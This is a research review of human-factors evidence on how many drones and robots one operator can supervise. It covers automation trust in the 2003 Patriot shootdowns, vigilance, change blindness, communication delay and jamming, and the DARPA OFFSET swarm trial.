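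More explanation is not always better. Wright, Chen and others reported in 2017 that people guiding a convoy with RoboLeader accepted fewer bad suggestions when it gave its reasons. When it gave still more information, some of it ambiguous, they became as complacent as people given no reasons. But a 2022 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, generally without extra workload. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) also reports benefits in air traffic control, with an imperfect aid for resolving conflicts between aircraft.

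Together, these results support showing the reasons for a recommendation, as long as they are short and help the operator tell a good recommendation from a bad one. For example, "Missile, because it is descending fast" helps only if the operator knows that a friendly aircraft coming in to land can look the same.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, on the night of 22–23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of the way it was flying. The battery sent an electronic challenge to identify the aircraft and got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's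 equipment. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The board found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

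In the same week, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after the aircraft's instruments warned of a threatening radar, but no one was injured. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the order was only to bring the launchers to readiness, but it led to a launch because the system was in automatic mode.

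In its 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main operations and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate is dangerous. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Several batteries could observe the same flight, which multiplied the opportunities for error. The board criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units and the largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

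John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's own review. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that tests had revealed misclassification problems before the war, but that the Army had not dealt with them adequately in the software, procedures or training. He criticises the whole organisation, not just the crews, for trusting automation uncritically. Training concentrated on routine drills, but crews supervising an automated weapon needed enough expertise to recognise when its picture of the situation was wrong.

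The students in the alarm experiments expected errors and could check a gauge, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little practice with false alarms and little independent information to check. Patriot batteries also have several people supervising one weapon system, so the incidents are not evidence about how many vehicles one person can handle. They do show that a human decision adds little protection if the person has a minute to decide and no good way to check whether the machine is wrong. Hawley therefore argues that keeping a person in control requires experienced crews and much more demanding training, in addition to a button for approving or stopping a launch.

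## What do supervisors of many vehicles fail to notice?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on an incorrect display, but operators can also miss what a correct display shows, or see it too late. In the four-drone experiment, most of the drones' waiting time came from problems the operators had apparently not noticed, but the researchers couldn't tell from the mouse logs why the operators missed them. An operator might have been bored, absorbed in another task, or reading a message when a drone's symbol changed. Other researchers have studied these causes separately.

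### Watching when little happens

Vigilance is a person's readiness to detect small changes that occur at unpredictable times. It tends to decline during long watches, and drone crews work very long ones. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, quotes a Predator pilot who described 90 percent of the job as sheer boredom, such as watching a house for 12 hours until someone came out.

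Wohleber and colleagues (2019) contrast two explanations for why vigilance declines. Peter Hancock blames the displays in typical experiments, which bore people and give them little sense of control. Real workplaces may not have such displays. Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that automation makes a decline more likely, however good the display, because it turns an active controller into a monitor. Warm's group found a decline in a 2005 experiment on drone operation. A better display could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but if Warm is right, the operator also needs a different job or more rest.

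Keeping watch can be tiring even when utilization, which leaves out time spent monitoring, is close to zero. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite an experiment in which absent-minded people did as well as others on a vigilance task but rated it as more mentally demanding. They use this result to dispute the view that people on a dull watch stop thinking about the task and respond mindlessly.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

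*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) studied boredom during a four-hour simulated mission. Thirty people each supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. The software required a decision on its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat in groups of three in a mock control room with snacks, magazines, phones and internet access. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

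On average, people gave the screen their full attention 34 percent of the time. For another 22 percent they watched it while doing something else, such as eating, and for the remaining 44 percent they didn't watch it at all. One person slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention declined over the first three hours, then levelled off. Yet people generally reacted faster to the software's prompts as the session went on, perhaps because they were still learning the task.

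According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, the simulation needed human input only 5 percent of the time, but people kept themselves busy for 11 percent, for example by ordering extra searches. People who did more of this extra work tended to find and destroy targets sooner, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets, which the software did best when left alone.

The winner watched the screen for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1 percent lower, although he spent about two hours arguing about politics with a woman in the same room. During the argument he turned back to his vehicles about 42 times an hour. Published figures for how much of the session he was distracted range from almost a third to 45 percent. The woman looked at her own laptop whenever he turned away, and she did not finish among the best.

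Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. Switching probably worked because the mission was slow. An operator who looks back every minute and a half can keep up with a vehicle that needs an hour to cross the map, but could miss a veto box that stays up for 30 seconds, like the one in the four-drone simulator.

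### Too little work and too much

Performance in the four-hour experiment varied widely rather than dropping across the board, as the Yerkes-Dodson curve predicts for people with very little to do. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, but five destroyed neither. An average score would hide those five, who matter most to anyone relying on the operator to act when a target finally appears.

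Supervisors with too little to do perform worse when their attention has moved elsewhere by the time a vehicle needs it. Overload also harms performance, because problems queue up and people take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they didn't use all the available information. Supervisors face both problems when a quiet watch suddenly becomes busy.

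In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu tested such a change in a simulated nuclear control room. Thirty-six people each monitored a reactor for four hours. An alarm sounded after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and they then had to follow a written procedure designed to take about 20 minutes. Half of them could use the internet, phones and books while they waited.

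Of the 18 people without these distractions, 14 cleared the alarm, compared with 8 of the 18 who had them. This seems to contradict the drone experiment, but the drone operators mostly answered short prompts, while the reactor operators had to work through a long and confusing procedure. The difference between the groups was also only just statistically significant, and how much attention people paid before the alarm did not predict how well they handled it. People without phones and books often looked around the laboratory instead.

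The success rate was 92 percent for the earliest alarm, 58 percent for the middle one and 33 percent for the latest. The last figure is weak evidence of fatigue, because those participants had only 30 minutes before the session ended, and the people who cleared the alarm took 51 minutes on average. The middle group had 90 minutes, an hour less than the earliest group, so the time limit may also explain part of the drop from 92 to 58 percent. None of the participants had worked in a nuclear plant, and they trained for only about 15 minutes.

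### Answering chat while missiles wait

Supervisors can neglect an urgent task while they attend to a less important one. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes this among 42 US Navy personnel supervising simulated Tomahawk missiles. They also received chat questions, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed. The researchers had told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and answering chat came last. Many still answered every message before dealing with an urgent request to redirect a missile.

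Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still replying to a message ten seconds after such a request arrived. Chatty people tended to have lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Chattiness therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because it wasn't part of the original design. The correlation also can't show that chatting lowered the scores, since people who were slow at everything would be slow to finish a message too. The evidence that trained personnel ignored a clear order of priorities is stronger than the evidence that doing so hurt their performance.

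The evidence that chat harmed situation awareness is weaker. The accuracy of people's answers did not differ significantly between workload levels. Cummings suggests that the questions may not have been sensitive enough, or that the chat window itself made some people lose track of the situation.

Cummings explains the fixation as a conflict between two ways of paying attention. Concentrating on a task makes people less sensitive to outside events, while watching for alerts requires them to expect interruptions. Chat may also be tempting because answering a superior's question takes less thought than choosing a missile. In the four-drone experiment, the active display had a similar effect without any messages, as operators became absorbed in improving the schedule.

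### Changes that people don't see

Operators can miss a change on a screen even when they are looking at it, a failure psychologists call change blindness. A symbol that moves or changes colour usually creates a brief visual signal that attracts the eye. If the operator blinks or a window closes at that moment, the operator can miss the signal and then can find the change only by comparing the screen with a memory of how it looked before.

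DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, tested change blindness with tasks like those of naval command staff. The display had only eight objects of interest, and participants had to identify the one that had changed. They needed at least two attempts in nearly a third of the trials. In 15 percent of the trials, they made three wrong choices and then did no better than guessing.

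Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, asked 18 students to report every change they saw on a map display that the US Army already used. The students sometimes also had to do another task on the system, such as sending a message, which opened windows over parts of the map.

| What changed | Share noticed |
|---|---|
| A symbol appeared or disappeared | 100% |
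| A symbol moved | About 90% |
| A symbol near the edge moved a short distance | Less than 75% |
| A symbol changed to another type of vehicle | About 75% |
| The same, between two similar-looking symbols | 53% |
| A symbol changed during another task or just as it ended | About 50% |

The map never showed more than two symbols, and one of them never changed, so these miss rates are high for such a simple display. But the students didn't know what the symbols would mean in a battle, and a trained soldier might pay more attention to a vehicle approaching from the edge of the map. The last row is the most relevant to supervising several vehicles, because an operator who has just rerouted one drone may close the planning window at the moment another drone changes course.

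Supervisors are also more likely to miss something when there are more changes to notice. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people noticed 79.6 percent of changes that occurred alone. When three occurred at once, they noticed 69.3 percent of them, and caught all three only 37 percent of the time. That is close to the 33 percent (0.693³) expected if each miss were independent. If misses are independent, an operator who notices 80 percent of single changes has about an 11 percent chance of noticing ten in a row.

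Recent changes to a display may also affect what supervisors notice. In the 2026 swarm experiments by Hunt and others, described earlier, people were worse at identifying a missing drone just after the swarm had grown much larger.

### Coming back to the task

After an interruption, the operator has to find out what changed and remember what still needs doing. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe a failure to do this in Australian air traffic control in 1998. A controller and a supervisor noticed that two Boeing 737s would come into conflict at 37,000 feet and marked the problem for later action. Traffic built up over the next 90 minutes, and a third controller came to help. All three then overlooked the conflict until one of the aircraft alerted them at the last minute.

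An operator can also lose track of what the vehicles are doing when software makes the decisions, even without leaving the screen. Researchers call this being out of the loop. If the software fails, as in the earlier route-planning example, the operator may have to work out what every vehicle is doing before taking over.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this problem in 1995 using an expert system that helped people make navigation decisions. When the system failed, people who had been working with more automation took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the lower awareness mainly to people passively following the problem instead of actively working on it. People lost less awareness when they were more involved in the decisions.

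The 2014 analysis described earlier supported the general pattern, but it found no intermediate level of automation that avoids the problem, which makes the remedy less certain. Neither study measured how long an operator needs to regain an understanding of ten vehicles. The time probably grows with the number of vehicles, because the operator has to check each one and work out how they affect each other.

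### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

An alert can help an operator who has missed a change, but it distracts one who has already seen it. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used an eye tracker to tell whether the operator had looked. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training, each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, with three computer-simulated operators controlling three drones. If the student did not look at the relevant part of the main map within three seconds of an important change, the system showed an alert, which was a message, a colour change or a flashing box. Each student did one session with these alerts and one without.

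Scores were significantly higher with the cues, but only among students whose first session had no cues. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues worked best for people who already knew the task, but practice could also explain the pattern. If practice and cues each added 10 points, students who got the cues second would improve by 20 points, while those who got them first would score the same both times. The average across both orders is therefore the fairer test, and it was higher with the cues.

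This is promising evidence for alerts that depend on where a person is looking, with some reservations. The score combined convoy health, speed and reports of late strikes in a formula that researchers had not validated as a measure of human performance. Eighty-eight percent of participants said they had not noticed the cues, which makes it hard to explain how the cues helped. The system also treats a change as noticed once someone looks at it, and it can't help a commander who is facing away from the main screen.

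The cues did not significantly speed up recovery from interruptions. During each session, the researchers twice took the students away to do another task. When the students returned to a complex decision, they typically took 11 seconds to act without the cues and 7 seconds with them. For simple decisions, they took 4 seconds without the cues and 5 seconds with them. Both versions of the display included a timeline of events, so the experiment did not test whether the timeline itself helped.

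Alerts that ignore what the operator is doing have less support. Mkrtchyan and colleagues had nine students supervise four vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one of which included chimes to remind them to check the screen. The chimes brought no overall benefit, and reminders to do what they were already doing confused some students. The most distracted student followed the pattern of the chimes and scored above the average for that session, but he scored higher in his second session, when he had no chimes and more practice. These students were distracted only 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in the earlier experiment on a very similar task, so the chimes had little distraction to reduce. The difference between the two groups also shows the risk of generalising about boredom from one set of people.

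A written log of events addresses missed changes more directly, because the operator no longer has to compare the screen with memory. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report that a table of changes made during an interruption appeared to work better than a video replay. Durlach and Chen also recommend a tool that lists changes, although they did not test one. But a log takes time to read. Vallières and others tested a similar tool in 2012 on work that combined several subtasks, and it appeared to make people less accurate at classifying objects.

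Software can also reduce interruptions by holding back messages. Cummings cites experiments in which messages were less disruptive when they arrived between tasks or related to the current one. Letting people choose when to accept an interruption generally improves their performance, but may leave them less prepared for one that can't wait. A system for drone operators would therefore need to distinguish urgent orders from routine questions, and sorting them wrongly could have serious consequences.

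There is little direct evidence that giving operators regular tasks keeps them alert, though the idea is plausible. In the four-hour experiment, people the software prompted every 10 minutes were no busier overall than those it prompted every 30, because everyone found extra things to do. Some of that extra activity interfered with tracking, so any added task should be useful and should not disturb work the software is doing well.

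Some of the evidence for shorter watches comes from the reactor experiment, but its time limit makes the effect hard to measure. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared complete rest with other interruptions during a vigilance task and, as its title suggests, favoured rest. This fits the view that watching takes effort, and it means that giving a tired operator another screen to monitor is a poor substitute for a break. Drone shifts can last 12 hours, three times as long as the longest sessions described here, so these experiments can't establish how long a safe shift would be.

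Selecting operators for their personality is harder to justify. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the best performers in the four-hour experiment, but Cummings warned that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon. In the experiment with chimes, the best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom, according to a questionnaire. People who played video games were worse at destroying targets in the four-hour mission, even though the two activities are similar. That result is a reason not to favour gamers automatically, but the experiment had only 30 participants, too few to justify excluding them.

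Training needs to include practice at shifting attention under pressure, because the Tomahawk operators already knew their priorities and many still answered the chat first. In a 1991 experiment that Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan cite, people given the best rule for ordering their tasks could not follow it when time pressure was high enough. A realistic exercise would interrupt trainees during a busy period, change something while they were dealing with the interruption, and check whether they noticed the change afterwards.

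## What happens when the link is slow or fails?

When the radio link is slow, the map shows where the vehicles were some time ago, so even an operator who watches the screen constantly can act on wrong information. Latency is the delay between an event or command at one end of a link and its appearance at the other. Researchers have studied how people cope with it since the early 1960s, when engineers were preparing to control machines on the Moon from Earth.

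### Moving, stopping and waiting

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people grasp a small block with a simple remote-controlled hand under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. They moved the hand, stopped, waited to see the result and then corrected the movement. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously.

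Because people waited so consistently, the researchers could predict how long a task would take with a delay from how people did it without one. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives a detailed formula, which in simplified form is

time with delay = time without delay + delay + corrections × (delay + reaction time).

Suppose a task takes 5 seconds without delay and the operator takes 0.2 seconds to react. With a 3-second delay, the task takes about 11 seconds if it needs one correction and 21 seconds if it needs four, so the number of times the operator has to stop and look matters as much as the length of the delay.

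Black (1970) confirmed this in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, using a more capable mechanical arm and a 3.5-second delay, which he created by running videotape from one recorder to another. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a plate over a peg. The tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay, and the time rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay hampered the final, precise positioning most. Without the delay, people made up for the flat television picture by moving the object back and forth until it looked right, but they couldn't do this when each movement took 3.5 seconds to appear.

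Waiting for delayed feedback slows operators down but can preserve their accuracy. In Pennington (1983), *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, four people lined up a simulated probe with a series of holes. They began alternating between moving and waiting when the delay was only a quarter of a second. They took steadily longer as the delay increased to 2 seconds, but aligned the probe just as accurately. Pennington had told them to put accuracy before speed, and the arm stayed still while they waited, which a fixed-wing drone can't do while its pilot waits for a picture.

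### How much delay can people tolerate?

Steering requires constant small corrections. If a remote driver steers left to correct a drift to the right, a half-second delay means that the picture still shows the drift after the car has begun to turn. The driver steers further left, overcorrects and has to steer back. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers 7 metres before the driver sees the effect of the first correction.

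Even short delays affect simple aiming. MacKenzie and Ware (1993) found in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* that with a lag of 225 milliseconds, people took 64 percent longer to hit targets on a screen and made more than three times as many errors. *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* (2025) puts the critical delay for remote surgery at 150 milliseconds. At 200 to 300 milliseconds, many of its participants paused after each movement to see the result before moving again. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people driving a small robot and found that speed and accuracy first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

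But 150 milliseconds is not a limit for every task. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 students drive through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and slower vehicles to overtake. The students did not do significantly worse with a delay of 150 milliseconds than with 50. The paper also summarises an earlier study by Brudnak, in which drivers with a delay of 500 milliseconds went 30 percent slower and strayed about two and a half times as far from their path.

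Supervisors can tolerate much longer delays because software on the vehicle makes the fast corrections. Of the nested loops described earlier, stability and steering no longer depend on the link, so delay affects only navigation and the mission. A 5-second delay makes hand steering almost impossible but hardly matters for an order to search a valley for 20 minutes. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recalls that he and Ferrell had shown by 1967 that supervisory control could get around the delay problem.

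People who work with remote machines report a similar pattern. In interviews for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, they accepted delays of at most 2 seconds for direct control. One ocean engineer accepted 7 to 15 seconds for low-level commands and 24 hours for high-level objectives. These are personal judgements and don't show how much delay someone supervising ten vehicles could tolerate, which depends on how quickly the situation changes. A 15-second delay would be harmless for a drone mapping a field, but would use up half of the 30 seconds operators had to veto a strike in the four-drone simulator.

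Aircraft controlled by satellite fall between these cases. A signal sent to a drone through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, travels up and down once, and the reply does the same. At the speed of light the round trip takes about half a second, and processing video adds to that. This delay matters far more just above a runway than on a long, straight leg. The US Air Force has traditionally had a crew near the runway take off and land its Predators and Reapers, while a distant crew controls the rest of the flight by satellite.

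### Why an unpredictable delay can be worse

People can learn to act earlier if the delay is constant. If the delay keeps changing, they can't tell whether a command has failed or is just late, and may repeat it.

Liu, Kwak and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network*, tested this by having 11 people remotely drive a one-tenth-scale car around a winding track. In one condition, the delay varied as it did on a real LTE (4G phone) network, averaging about 95 milliseconds. In another, it stayed at 358 milliseconds, the longest delay the researchers had measured on that network. Compared with driving without added delay, the variable delay doubled lap times and tripled the number of times drivers left their lane. The constant delay was almost four times the average variable delay, but it raised lap times by half and doubled the number of lane departures.

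Drivers with the constant delay at first thought the task was easy, drove too fast and made many errors, but improved over five laps. Drivers with the variable delay tried harder and still did badly on every lap. Some began to alternate between moving and stopping, which earlier research had found only with constant delays of more than a second. Liu and colleagues suggest holding back the frames that arrive early so that every frame appears with the same delay. The sharp bends and small car may have exaggerated the effect, so the exact ratios are unlikely to apply to other vehicles.

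Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Effects of Small Latency Variations in 2D Target Selection Tasks*, Schmid, Röhr and colleagues (2026) had 32 people click on targets while the delay varied by up to 50 milliseconds either way. The variation slowed people slightly when the targets were still but made no significant difference when the targets moved. The paper also describes a driving simulation by Davis and others in which the delay averaged 700 milliseconds and was either constant or varied between 400 and 1,100. The varying delay made drivers worse at keeping to their lane but had no other measured effect. Large, unpredictable changes therefore seem to do more harm than small ones, though few studies have tested this.

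None of these participants supervised several vehicles. Variable delay could cause a further problem for a supervisor if each vehicle's data is a different age. Two drones could look safely apart on the map only because one position is 1 second old and the other is 10 seconds old.

### How delay reduces fan-out

Delay reduces the number of vehicles one person can supervise by making each interaction longer. In the earlier example, each drone flew alone for 270 seconds and then needed 30 seconds of attention, which gave a fan-out of 10. Suppose the operator gives five commands during each interaction and checks the result of each, and the link adds 2 seconds every time. If the operator waits, interaction time rises to 40 seconds and

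fan-out = 270 ÷ 40 + 1 = 7.75.

In the queueing model used earlier, this would keep an operator with seven drones busy 77 percent of the time instead of 64, and the average drone would wait 55 seconds for help instead of 29. To stay busy less than 70 percent of the time, the operator would have to give up one drone.

Combining the five commands into one order, such as a play, would recover most of the loss. The operator would wait only once, so interaction time would be 32 seconds and fan-out would be about 9.4. In the manipulation experiments, too, time depended on the number of waits.

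The operator could also use the delay to help another drone. Two seconds is too short for that, given the time it takes to switch between drones. A one-minute delay is long enough, but the operator then must track several unfinished orders and may leave one waiting, as happened with the spoken plays in the IMPACT experiment.

### Showing where the vehicle is now

A predictive display estimates a vehicle's current position from its last known position, its speed and sometimes the commands already sent. The operator might see delayed video with an outline of the vehicle drawn further along the road.

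Musicant and colleagues summarise several tests of predictive displays. In Brudnak's study with a 500-millisecond delay, a predictive display increased speed by 29 percent and reduced path deviation by 35 percent compared with driving with the same delay and no prediction. Drivers recovered most of their lost speed but still strayed about 60 percent further than with no delay. In a study by Dybvik and others with a 700-millisecond delay, prediction improved performance by 20 percent but did not significantly reduce workload.

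In their own experiment, Musicant and colleagues found no benefit from prediction at a delay of 150 milliseconds, probably because that delay had done so little harm. Prakash and others, however, found that prediction significantly reduced path deviation at delays of 70 to 150 milliseconds. Their drivers were cornering and changing lanes at 10 kilometres per hour, while Musicant and colleagues' students also had to judge traffic and pedestrians. Predicting the vehicle's own movement is more useful for the first kind of task, because it can't show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the camera recorded the picture.

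The same idea can help an operator aim a drone's camera. *Augmenting camera images for operators of unmanned aerial vehicles* describes a simulation by the Dutch research organisation TNO in which a computer near the control station draws the camera's view of the landscape from a 3D database. The computer can calculate which area the camera should be covering before the delayed picture arrives.

Sheridan writes that this kind of compensation is appropriate only for direct control and unnecessary for supervisory control. That is reasonable if the delay is short compared with the time between orders, but supervisors also need to know where their vehicles are. With a 2-second delay, a drone moving at 30 metres per second is 60 metres from its displayed position, and with a 30-second delay it is 900 metres away. In the OFFSET field exercise, described in the next section, vehicle data lagged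 by about half a minute. An operator relying on positions that old could order a drone around a threat it has already reached.

The display should therefore also show how old each position is, for example by fading the symbol or surrounding it with a circle that grows until new data arrives. Otherwise, a drone that has stopped sending data looks the same as one that is hovering. This recommendation rests mainly on that reasoning, since the predictive-display experiments did not test it. Pennington's simulation had a related feature, an arrow that appeared immediately to confirm that the computer had received a command. Participants found it most helpful with the longer delays. A drone display would also need to distinguish between commands that the control station has accepted, that the drone has received and that the drone has carried out.

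### What vehicles do when the link drops

The operator's orders still arrive over a slow link, but if the link is lost, the vehicle has to follow rules set in advance.

| Response | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | A short interruption does not stop the work | The vehicle may carry out an order that the operator has since cancelled |
| Loiter or stop | The operator knows where to look for it | It uses fuel and may be in danger where it is |
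| Return to base, or to where the link last worked | The operator is more likely to get it back | The task is left undone, and several vehicles may arrive together |

Designers can combine these responses, such as by having a drone circle for five minutes and then fly home. The operator can estimate the drone's position during the outage only by knowing which rule it is following and when it lost the link. If ten drones have different rules, the operator must keep ten such estimates in mind. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) cites earlier evidence that losing information worsens operators' performance, awareness and trust and increases their workload.

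The workload can be highest just after the link returns. Suppose ten working drones all lose contact for five minutes. If each needs help after 270 seconds on average, with the same random variation as in the queueing example, about seven will need help when the link returns. At 30 seconds each, the operator needs three and a half minutes to deal with them, and the remaining drones may need help in the meantime. The operator must also check the drones that haven't reported a problem. The usual queueing model misses this burst because it assumes that drones run into trouble independently, whereas an outage leaves them all without help at once.

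In August 2025, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network cut off a whole fleet in this way. It disrupted communications with two dozen uncrewed boats during a US Navy test off California and halted operations for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report carried by Marine Link (2026). Starlink problems left operators unable to connect to their boats in several Navy tests, including this one. The boats could drift until the network recovered, but aircraft would have needed enough fuel to circle or a safe way home.

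Even a working link can limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. In *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, Wilkins quotes an assessment that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". If ten vehicles share a link that can carry only five video streams, the operator can't watch all ten at once, no matter how attentive they are.

### Jamming in Ukraine

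Jamming is harder to plan for than an accidental outage because an enemy can choose when and where it happens. It is also likely to affect several drones at once if they fly through the same area.

In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, Gosselin-Malo (2025) interviewed an analyst who helps train drone pilots in a Ukrainian National Guard unit. He said that many Russian systems could now jam almost all the frequencies his unit might use. When a pilot loses control, say, ten minutes into a flight, the unit studies the frequencies, altitude and route to find out why. After many flights, the analysts look for patterns and tell pilots which radio and video frequencies still work.

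The interview shows that keeping even one drone connected can depend on analysts and engineers as well as the pilot. A claim that one person controls 20 drones in a jammed area should therefore include the people who find usable frequencies and change the radios. The interview is not evidence of how many drones one person can supervise, because these pilots fly first-person-view drones, which they steer by hand through the drone's camera.

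Both sides in the war also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the link open despite radio jamming, but the pilot still has to fly them by hand. A drone that can navigate and search by itself needs less of the pilot's attention and can keep working without a link.

### Autonomy that nobody can correct

A drone that can do more without a link can also make more mistakes that the operator is unable to stop. Suppose jamming cuts the link to a drone on its way to attack a vehicle, and the operator then learns that the vehicle is friendly. A drone that needs consent and hasn't received it will hold its fire, but one working by exception, which attacks unless vetoed, will go ahead because no veto can reach it.

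Even a working link can weaken the veto if it is slow. If the warning takes 10 seconds to reach the operator and the veto takes 10 seconds to get back, the operator has only 10 seconds of a 30-second veto period to decide.

A designer could require the drone to have received a recent signal from the control station before it fires. The operator's silence would then count as permission only while the link was working, but an enemy could prevent every attack by jamming it. Without the requirement, jamming would not prevent attacks, but the operator's silence would count as permission even when the link was down.

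The rule can differ between actions. A drone without a link could keep avoiding other aircraft and continue its search, but hold its fire. This limits the harm from a mistaken attack but lets some real targets escape. Someone has to choose the rule before takeoff, without knowing what will have changed by the time the link fails.

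## What have field trials and operational use shown?

Most of the experiments described so far took place in simulators. Field trials are a better test of whether one person can supervise many real vehicles, because they also involve wind, failing radio links, vehicles that break, and work such as charging batteries and retrieving crashed drones. But that person usually has a lot of help from people who aren't counted in the best-known vehicle-to-operator ratios.

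### One hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The largest trials were part of OFFSET, a DARPA programme that aimed to use up to 250 small drones and ground robots at once in a city. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two teams each brought a swarm. Adams and colleagues, members of one team, studied that team's two operators, whom the programme called "swarm commanders". The two took turns, so one person normally operated the whole swarm.

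The team prepared a mission plan before each shift. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town and the vehicles in it, and started each phase of the plan by pressing a virtual button. Many of the first orders were to survey the outside of a building. Brown and Adams (2023) explain in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that each of these orders takes five drones, four for the walls and one for the roof. Software picked the nearest suitable drones, so the commander did not have to name them, and the drones then planned their own routes. On one day, a plan with eight orders was supposed to send out all 91 real vehicles.

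The vehicles searched for printed tags that stood for things such as civilians, bombs and enemy fighters. Some tags had Bluetooth transmitters that could disable a vehicle until a "medic" revived it.

The algorithm described earlier estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts it produced 12,181 usable estimates, covering about 17 hours. Of these, 377 counted as overload, about 31 minutes in total, or 3.1 percent (the paper reports 3.2). None counted as underload. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a mixed swarm of 100 robots on a realistic mission.

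A third of the overload occurred in the two-hour shift with visitors described earlier, while four other shifts had none. During the first 35 minutes of that shift, when the visitors were watching, 16.2 percent of the estimates counted as overload. The team wanted to show the visitors as many moving vehicles as possible. Drones that take off together often block each other, and commanders normally give them time to find a way around. This time the commander issued new orders early, which added to the work.

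The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four and a quarter minutes. The network kept failing, so the team had switched to 30 virtual vehicles, and the commander was struggling to get orders through to them. The number of vehicles was a poor guide to workload in this case. Later in the same shift, drones of an older type started falling out of the sky, probably because of the wind. The commander's display was not receiving data from the vehicles then, so the order to bring the drones back was delayed.

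### How big was the swarm?

Adams and colleagues write that swarms at the exercise had up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, plus up to 100 virtual vehicles. Brown and Adams give 139 and 44 as the size of the team's entire fleet. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before they needed a new battery, so many were on the ground at any moment. The figures therefore don't show that one person controlled 183 real vehicles at once.

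In the shift with the visitors, the commander had 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The commander reached 103 different vehicles sent out only after the team added 30 virtual ones. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working at once, all of them virtual. The team's largest real swarm, 140 vehicles, came in the last shift, when both commanders worked side by side and split the area.

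Virtual vehicles are also easier to supervise because, in this system, they could not block each other and always carried out their orders. Four of the 12 shifts used only virtual vehicles because rain forced the team indoors. The exercise is therefore good evidence that one person can run a swarm of somewhat fewer than 100 real vehicles when not all of them are moving at once, but weaker evidence that one person can run 100 or more.

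### What made the commanders' job harder

Both commanders said picking vehicles one by one added to their workload. When the team mixed real and virtual vehicles, the software would assign either kind to a task, so one commander had to pick out only the virtual drones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety staff. This commander reported feeling "red lined" when such work went on without a break. The added workload is consistent with the fan-out formula, because each vehicle picked by hand requires another interaction.

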